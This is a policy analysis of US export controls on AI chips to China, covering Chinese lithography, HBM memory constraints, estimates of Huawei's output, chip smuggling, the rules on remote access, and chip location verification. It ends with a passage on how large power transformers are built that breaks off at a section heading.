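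ASML also services the machines it has already sold in China. Two senators, one from each party, introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The bill would ban both sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment in countries such as China, and it calls on allies to match American controls, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress was expected to take up in December. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill goes "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do any business in China, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

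A sales ban stops SMIC from expanding but leaves its existing machines printing chips for years. A ban on servicing could shrink that capacity by cutting off ASML's engineers and spare parts, although nobody outside the Chinese factories knows how well their staff could maintain the machines without ASML. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, which would be €6.5 billion at 2025's sales of €32.7 billion. Most of the direct cost of the bill would therefore fall on a Dutch company, which helps explain why the Dutch government opposes it much more strongly than most members of Congress do.

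### China's own lithography machines

In July 2026 China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, with deliveries to major chipmakers planned for the same year, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The numbers are small. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, against 130 a year from ASML. (ASML sold 279 DUV machines in 2025, but that total includes simpler types.)

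Low and colleagues expect Chinese DUV machines to make 7 nanometer chips on a large commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. They assume that China, from where it is now, will take as long as ASML did to get from each milestone to the next. A month after they published the forecast, news came that production had begun, which makes an earlier date somewhat more likely. But the machines still have to be proven in a working factory. SMEE, a Shanghai company founded in 2002 to make Chinese lithography machines, built a prototype for 90 nanometer chips in 2011 but has never sold it commercially. Chinese chipmakers preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them.

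The EUV effort is much further from production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it, partly from components of old ASML machines, and it filled nearly a whole factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not made any working chips. Its weakest part was the optics. The mirrors that focus EUV light take months to produce, and Zeiss, the German company that makes them, supplies only ASML.

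A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source in October 2026. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it delivers 15 watts, contains 90 percent Chinese parts by the company's count, and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. Because the coating on the wafer needs a fixed dose of light, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long per exposure as a 250-watt one.

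Estimates of when China will succeed differ by a decade, partly because they refer to different events. The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Low and colleagues forecast large-scale commercial production between 2037 and 2039. Both could be right, because ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and was shipping early machines by 2006, but commercial chips came only in 2019. A few working chips in 2030 would matter a great deal politically but add almost nothing to China's computing power.

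China could develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. Its engineers know which approach worked, and its projects employ people who helped develop it and can draw on a $48 billion state fund. AI tools may also speed up the software and simulation work. But Chinese suppliers are weak in less visible parts of the process, and provide less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coating even for older DUV machines. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) reports that Korean specialists doubt China will have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that Chinese institutions publicize prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. He recalls a similar announcement about a DUV machine some years ago and has not heard of anyone using that machine in mass production.

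### How HBM became the tightest limit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies. The manufacturer etches vertical channels through each die, fills them with copper, grinds the silicon down to a few hundredths of a millimeter and bonds eight or twelve dies together. The stack sits beside the processor on a slab of silicon with thousands of tiny wires, so the processor receives far more data per second than it could from memory on a circuit board.

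Stacking memory chips makes failure more likely because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers came out right 85 percent of the time, only 27 percent of the stacks would work. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has reached yields of 20 to 30 percent on HBM3E, the generation used in the H200, according to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026).

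Until late 2024 Huawei could buy HBM from South Korea. In December 2024 BIS added HBM to the control list if its data rate exceeds 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of the stack's footprint. Every type of HBM in production at the time exceeded that limit. The agency also applied the foreign direct product rule, so Samsung and SK Hynix need an American license to ship HBM to China from their Korean factories.

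The rule took effect around the end of the year, and Chinese companies had prepared for it. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each in the last months of 2024. It then works out how much was left by 2026:

1. The stacks held 208 million gigabytes. If 80 percent went to Huawei, it had about 166 million.
2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910B chips with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. Allowing for the fifth of chips that fail during packaging, these used up about 122 million gigabytes.
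3. The remaining 45 million or so gigabytes are enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which about 280,000 would work.

The stockpile thus gave Huawei roughly two years of production after the ban. If the rule had taken effect when BIS first considered it, the memory shortage would have begun in 2025.

From 2027, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT, for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reports from autumn 2026 disagree about CXMT's progress. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has started making HBM3E in small quantities. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, finds that no Chinese company is making HBM in volume yet, even though Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own HBM and does not name a supplier. Epoch AI offers a partial explanation. It thinks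 the memory in one version of Huawei's Ascend 950 is closer to the low-power DRAM in phones, which CXMT already makes in large numbers.

### Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a model of Huawei's chip production. For each source of memory, the model divides the estimated supply by the amount one chip needs, then converts the resulting number of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). The last column here breaks down Epoch AI's total by type of chip, using the chips' rated speeds.

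| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Low-power DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Korean HBM from the stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

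Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million Nvidia H100s. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each has six to seven times the computing power, so Huawei's total is about 4 percent of Nvidia's. It would be 6 percent at the end of the uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei.

Some of the inputs are little better than guesses. Epoch AI estimated smuggling by converting unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products into memory at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative, but the resulting 80,000 chips in 2026 barely affect the total. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM matters more, and it is probably too high for 2026 if Downing is right about CXMT's volumes, especially since the 950DT was not due out until the last quarter.

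Other analysts reached similar results. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Institute for Progress found that, without chip exports to China or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. The lower figure is based on the 8-bit performance of Nvidia's newer chips and the higher one on their 4-bit performance. None of these analysts has access to internal data from SMIC or CXMT, and they rely on largely the same public roadmaps and industry estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

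### Why memory will matter less by 2028

About 43 percent of Huawei's computing output in the table comes from chips with foreign HBM. To see what China could sustain alone, Epoch AI also models Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM, which excludes the 950PR as well as the chips with foreign HBM. Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis estimates that the DRAM wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month will rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip, and assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese designers compete for it.

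The gap with Nvidia is then the product of two ratios:

gap in computing power = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte of HBM

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Computing power (the product) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

A direct count gives the same answer. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents are about 190 times as many.

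If Huawei had as much usable memory as Nvidia, its computing capacity would trail Nvidia's by a factor of 2.7 in 2026 and nine in 2028. CXMT's expansion removes most of Huawei's memory shortage between those years, but the amount of computing Huawei gets from each gigabyte falls further behind Nvidia's. These changes partly offset each other, so the total gap shrinks only by half.

Nvidia's progress in logic explains much of the rise from 2.7 to 9. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, but SMIC's next process raises transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the speed increase has to come from larger dies or more dies in a package, both of which lower the yield. Nvidia can also enlarge its packages, and it gets denser dies from TSMC. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in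 late 2024.

Nvidia's response to the worldwide memory shortage accounts for part of the change. It originally planned about a terabyte of memory for the Rubin Ultra, a chip expected in 2028, but has since considered versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. Less memory per chip means more computing power per gigabyte, so the factor of nine could turn out much higher or lower. Huawei could also reduce the memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic per gigabyte, and SMIC's wafer output might become the limit.

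Controls on HBM should therefore hurt Huawei most in the next year or two, and lithography controls increasingly after that. More smuggling would not close much of the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China puts 18 times as many wafers into HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips. Nvidia would make several times that even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

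### Reasons to doubt the rated gap

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic performance, and Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Huawei's 2026 chips with Chinese HBM have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's, so the bandwidth gap that year is 71 times, compared with nearly 200 times in H100-equivalents. In 2028 the gap is 32 times for bandwidth and 100 times in H100-equivalents. For work limited by memory speed, such as generating a chatbot's answers, Huawei is therefore less far behind than in the main estimate. It may also match Nvidia on bandwidth per dollar, assuming prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300.

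Huawei also links far more chips into one system. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 chips, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects 8,192. A SuperPoD's rated 4-bit speed equals that of about 17 of Nvidia's current racks. Data moving between distant chips in a SuperPoD passes through shared links that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on how well the software keeps related work close together. "Mixture of experts" models suit this design. They consist of many sub-networks and use only a few for each word, so an operator can spread the sub-networks over thousands of chips that exchange short messages. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works across a whole SuperPoD.

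Linking chips can only help Huawei use more of their rated speed, not increase the number of chips it has. Even if Huawei's chips somehow achieved 100 percent of their rated speed in practice while Nvidia's achieved 40 percent, Nvidia's total output for 2026 would still be about 10 times Huawei's, down from 26 times.

LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack one logic die on top of another, could do more in the long run. It would get around SMIC's limits by fitting two layers of transistors into the area of one. Huawei says its first folded phone chip (2026) has 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter than its predecessor. The equipment for bonding the layers comes mostly from European companies such as EV Group and Besi, and export controls do not cover most of it. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

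An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip because it gives off far more heat and its larger dies are more often defective. Both dies in a stack have to work, so with the yields in the earlier example, about half of two-die stacks of phone chips would be good (0.7 × 0.7), but only about 1 percent of stacks of 800-square-millimeter dies would be. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028. LogicFolding is therefore a reason to be cautious about forecasts for the 2030s, but it barely affects those for 2028.

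Huawei's software, however, adds to Nvidia's advantage. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, makes it harder for programmers to get the rated speed out of an Ascend chip. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. CANN should improve as Chinese companies use it more, and the scarcity of Nvidia chips gives them good reason to work with it. For now, the performance gap between Huawei and Nvidia is probably wider than the rated gap for training models, though it could be narrower for running them if Huawei's large systems perform as intended.

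### Do the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

A common objection to the controls is that they give China an industry it would otherwise have lacked. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes this case in detail, citing a TrendForce projection that domestic suppliers will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Chinese companies' share of China's chipmaking equipment market rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. Their share reached 40 percent in equipment for etching and thin-film deposition, which carve and add layers on the wafer.

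China was seeking self-sufficiency in chips well before the US controls. In 2014 and 2015, the government launched a program that has since received an estimated $150 billion in public money. It aimed for Chinese chips to meet 70 percent of domestic demand by 2025, but they met about 30 percent. Defenders of the controls can fairly argue that China would have pursued self-sufficiency whatever the United States did.

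But the missed target also supports the objection. According to CSIS, the program struggled because Chinese customers did not want inferior Chinese products. Once they feared losing access to foreign ones, they started buying domestic chips and tools, which gave the suppliers revenue and practical experience that subsidies alone had not provided. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China would be growing much faster if Chinese chipmakers were not deliberately replacing American equipment. The secret EUV project also fits this account, because it belongs to a six-year program that began around 2019, shortly after the United States started pressing the Dutch government to block EUV sales.

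The growing domestic share of China's AI chip purchases is weaker evidence that the controls have backfired than it seems, because the share can rise while the total falls. Suppose Chinese companies buy 80 foreign AI chips and 20 domestic ones. If controls cut the foreign chips to 30 and domestic output rises to 30, the domestic share goes from 20 to 50 percent, but the companies have 60 chips instead of 100. Chinese officials also raise the share when they turn away H20s or H200s. The controls aim to reduce the total, and they would backfire on that measure only if they added more domestic chips than they kept out foreign ones. That seems a long way off. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2028 output using Chinese HBM at about 1 million H100e, while Chinese companies sought US approval for more than three times that many H200s and similar chips in six months.

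Progress has been slowest in the equipment that matters most for AI. CSIS thinks the gains in tools probably come from sales of equipment for older generations of chips. People in the EUV project, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, told Reuters that the restrictions had for years slowed China's drive for self-sufficiency and had constrained Huawei's advanced chips. But Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 companies would achieve over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes his prediction seriously and concludes that controls can at best slow Huawei and SMIC.

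The objection is stronger over ten years than over three, especially for the MATCH Act. Low and colleagues see Chinese factories' reluctance to use domestic lithography machines as a serious obstacle, since a manufacturer can only fix the faults that show up on a real production line. If ASML could no longer sell or service DUV machines in China, the factories would have to use Chinese machines. At 20 machines in 2027, domestic manufacturers could not come close to replacing ASML, so the bill would probably reduce China's chip output for several years. But it would also give those manufacturers committed customers, which they have never had.

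## How restricted chips still reach Chinese companies

Chinese companies also use American chips that nobody licensed for them. Smugglers divert finished chips to China through third countries. Chinese designers have used intermediaries to get dies made in foreign factories, as Huawei did at TSMC. Companies also rent computing power in overseas data centers, which was largely legal until November 2026. The size of these flows shows how well the United States can enforce a cutoff.

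### Counting smuggled chips

Smugglers don't report their sales, so analysts work from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about three times the computing power of all the H20s that China bought legally before the April 2025 ban.

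Epoch AI made two separate calculations, one of which starts with chips leaving the legitimate supply chain. Court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the total. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company, and Bloomberg reported a large gap in the inventory of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

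Some allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the total. It then raises it again to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. This second correction matters far more. Epoch AI guesses that about 25 percent of smuggling comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Suppose that 150,000 H100e from the known cases really arrived:

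| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | about 190,000 |
| 25 percent | 600,000 |
| 10 percent | 1.5 million |

This simple version comes close to Epoch AI's own result for the method, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from a single guess.

The other calculation starts with sellers inside China. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them. Epoch AI multiplies the probable number of dealers in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, estimated at about 200 to 12,000, and then adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own supply. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

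Epoch AI averages the two results, giving more weight to the estimate from diversion cases. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are independent. Both methods use some of the same press investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. But that estimate started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modeled its dealer calculation on CNAS's, so the agreement adds little confidence. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers carried newer chips.

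Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their computing power tripled as smugglers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The H20 ban also pushed buyers toward the black market. The US government has since broken up several large operations, which should reduce smuggling. But H200 server prices have tripled in mainland China, making each successful shipment more profitable.

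### What the estimate implies for China's total

Epoch AI describes its median estimate of 660,000 H100e as roughly a third of China's computing capacity, which implies a total of about 2 million. The known cases come to nearly 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, so legal supply must have been around 1.15 million. Adding the median to that gives a slightly lower total of about 1.8 million.

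Because smuggled chips are part of the total, any error in the smuggling estimate changes both numbers:

| Smuggled (H100e) | China's total, with 1.15 million from legal supply | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.4 million | 20 percent |
| 660,000 | 1.8 million | 36 percent |
| 1.6 million | 2.75 million | 58 percent |

By the median estimate, smuggling increased China's computing capacity by more than half. Even by the low estimate, it brought in several times as much capacity as the roughly 80,000 licensed H200s that Nvidia's accounts suggest for the quarter to October 2026. The controls still cost Chinese buyers money, since smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

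### The gap in Malaysia's trade data

Customs records offer a way to check for smuggling without relying on informants or journalists. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

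Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because a Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring the servers correctly, while the exporter has good reason to hide their destination. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the median smuggling estimate.

But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the expected destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who sells it on to China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The customs category also covers ordinary servers with no AI chips, and servers with H20s that were legal at the time. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but that explains only a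 small part of a sixfold difference.

Shipment records showing the model and the buyer could settle the question. Without them, an analyst could check whether the gap widened when the United States tightened its rules, and whether a similar gap exists for goods that nobody has a reason to smuggle. Either way, the $3 billion should not be added to the 660,000 H100e, because the same servers could appear in both figures.

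### Megaspeed and late detection

The Megaspeed case shows how little American officials know about where chips go after they leave the factory. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion. When Nvidia counted the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found about 86,000. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials suspect the company of passing on Nvidia chips. The missing 50,000 could also include chips in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

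At the time, exporters generally needed no license to ship AI chips to a Singapore company for use in Malaysia, so BIS had no application to review and no license conditions to enforce. A discrepancy of 50,000 chips went undetected until the manufacturer, which profits from each sale, took an inventory.

Even when BIS notices something, a case can take a long time to become public. In the Supermicro affair, the agency put a hold on shipments to the front company long before prosecutors announced charges. House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) describes a bill that would pay and protect people who report export violations to BIS; the Senate passed it in May 2026. Employees of companies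 that sell and buy servers know things that customs officers don't, so rewards may be among the cheaper ways to detect a larger share of violations.

### Chips made abroad for Chinese designers

Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases does not include smuggled high-bandwidth memory or the roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers that Huawei obtained in 2024. The $500 million figure also understates the size of the leak, because a raw wafer costs a small fraction of what the finished AI chips on it are worth.

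A foundry may not know who will finally use the chips it makes. To address this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* in January 2025. Under this rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted data center chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved list, or if a trusted company confirms that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

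In November 2026 BIS narrowed these exceptions for chip designers in countries where AI chip imports require a US export license, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. The change makes it harder to use a design company in those countries as a front.

Enforcement should work better against disguised orders for AI dies than against smuggling. Very few companies outside China can make advanced AI dies, and TSMC, the largest, would lose far more if it were cut off from American tools than it could earn from a disguised Chinese order. Finished chips, by contrast, pass through many distributors and cloud companies, some of which exist only to resell them.

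### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy, because selling computing power over a network did not count as an export. The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives the results. BIS took this position in an opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

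BIS's 2023 rules required a license to supply restricted chips to Chinese companies' own overseas data centers. The AI diffusion rule then made this part of a worldwide license requirement. When BIS abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025, it left unclear whether the older requirement still applied.

The uncertainty lasted a year, until May 31, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated that the requirement was older than the diffusion rule and had remained in force throughout. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the statement as closing an ambiguity the rollback had created. D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

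BIS allowed "bona fide" data center operators that had bought chips in the meantime to keep using and servicing them "until further notice", but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS never defined "bona fide". The guidance also did not restrict rentals, so a Chinese company could still rent chips from a Malaysian owner.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to chip rentals on November 16 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule mostly restricts the supply of chips rather than their rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they know it will go to a data center supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. If a data center takes on such customers after its chips have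 arrived, its owner or operator must get the license.

A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one site or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s, at 15,832 units each, or around 330 B200s, at about 36,000 each. The B200s would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's standard racks. DeepSeek said it trained V3, its main model of late 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast at arithmetic as H100s. A company renting 750 H100s could repeat that run in about five months. The limit therefore allows a company to train a model like V3, but not to carry out the much larger training runs of late 2026.

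The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the required monthly reports are filed. Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor, but it still needs a license if it knows the chips will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

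Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but it matters much less to an operator that has all the chips it wants.

Several features could weaken the rule:

- BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so the effect depends on how many it approves.
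- Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The same chips can train a language model, so someone has to check what the customer is running.
- The license requirement depends on an export or on a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company renting chips inside the United States therefore seems to fall outside it.

Enforcement will also need help from the host countries. Commerce has threatened import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but BIS has to apply it.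 Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge them.

Rentals arguably deserve more lenient treatment than smuggling. The United States can end a rental within months by pressuring the data center's operator, whereas it will probably never recover a chip smuggled to Shenzhen. A company that rents abroad also has less reason to buy from Huawei. But a customer that trains a model on rented chips can copy the weights to China and keep the model after the contract ends. Being able to cut off access later is therefore more useful against companies that rent chips to run their models than against those that rent them for training.

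### Checking where a chip is

Members of Congress from both parties want a way to verify the location of exported chips. Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have the Commerce Department require that advanced chips have a location check in place before export, and sellers would have to report diversion or tampering. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lets sellers choose among methods including on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and electronic checks.

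An electronic check of a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another computer cannot answer for it. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, and the mainland is farther.

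A fast reply can thus show that a chip is not in China. A slow reply proves little because network congestion could explain it, and a chip that never replies may be in a warehouse. Still, if 50,000 of one company's chips stopped replying, inspectors would know to investigate that company long before a journalist counted servers. The checks would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China. They would also miss rentals, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. To catch rentals, officials need to know who the customer is, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot enforce its existing policies without some form of customer identity check.

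Nvidia objected in August 2025 that building tracking or shutdown features into chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. A shutdown feature would be dangerous if an attacker gained control of it. A location check carries less risk because it only has to measure a delay. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says such checks can work without government surveillance. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates location in a similar way, which weakened the company's case.

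Beijing's objection is harder to answer. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown features, citing calls in Congress for tracking. The bill's supporters can reply that it requires only a location check, but it also directs the government to assess and develop further security mechanisms, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). A Chinese buyer therefore cannot be sure that later chips will only report their location. Buyers in other countries might have the same worry. Lost sales in China would be modest for now, because officials there already turn away most licensed chips.

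The bill has broad support in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June, a group of companies that track sensitive shipments endorsed it (Perlo, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, 2026), though they might well gain business from it. By July, Senate leaders planned to include it in the annual defense bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Even if the bill passes, the checks would begin with newly exported chips, and older ones will remain useful to smugglers and their customers for years.

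## Why large transformers are scarce

In the United States, getting a large transformer often takes longer than building the AI data center that needs it. The wait is long mostly because of how manufacturers build transformers.

### How a transformer works

A transformer has coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the input coil magnetizes the core in one direction and then the other, 60 times a second in the United States, and the changing field induces a voltage in the output coil. Every turn of wire has the same voltage, so the number of turns sets the result:

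output voltage / input voltage = output turns / input turns

A transformer cannot create power. If it cuts the voltage to a tenth, the current rises tenfold.

Grids use high voltages because the power that a wire wastes as heat grows with the square of the current. Suppose a three-wire line carries 100 megawatts to a data center 20 kilometers away, and each wire has a resistance of 1 ohm:

current = power / (√3 × voltage)

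loss = 3 × current² × resistance

| Line voltage | Current in each wire | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| 230 kilovolts | 251 amperes | 0.19 megawatts |
| 23 kilovolts | 2,510 amperes | 18.9 megawatts |

At 23 kilovolts, the line would waste almost a fifth of the power, so the utility sends it at 230 kilovolts and a transformer at the site lowers the voltage. The transformer does this with a pair of coils that have, say, 800 turns on the grid side and 80 on the other. Because the line has three wires, the transformer usually has three such pairs on one core. Even if it wastes only half a percent of the power, it produces 500 kilowatts of heat, so the coils sit in a tank of oil that cools and insulates them.

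### How manufacturers build one

1. **Core.** The manufacturer buys grain-oriented electrical steel, which contains about 3 percent silicon. Its crystals line up in one direction, so it magnetizes easily along the sheet. Workers cut sheets about a quarter of a millimeter thick and stack thousands of them. A coating on each sheet keeps stray currents from circulating through the core and heating it.
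2. **Coils.** Winders wrap paper-covered copper around a cylinder, largely by hand, and insert spacers so that oil can flow between the turns. A large coil can take weeks.
3. **Insulation and assembly.** Workers fit barriers of dense pressed board, lower the coils onto the core and connect the tap changer, a switch that adds or removes turns to keep the output voltage steady.
4. **Drying.** Paper and board absorb moisture, which weakens them as insulators. The assembly spends days in a heated vacuum chamber before workers seal it in its tank and add oil.
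5. **Testing.** Engineers measure losses and temperature and apply voltage pulses that imitate lightning. After a failure, workers may have to take the unit apart and rewind a coil.
6. **Transport.** The largest transformers are the size of a two-story house and weigh as much as 400 tons, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. They need special railcars or trailers and a route with strong enough bridges. A crew then finishes the assembly on site.

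### Why output grows slowly

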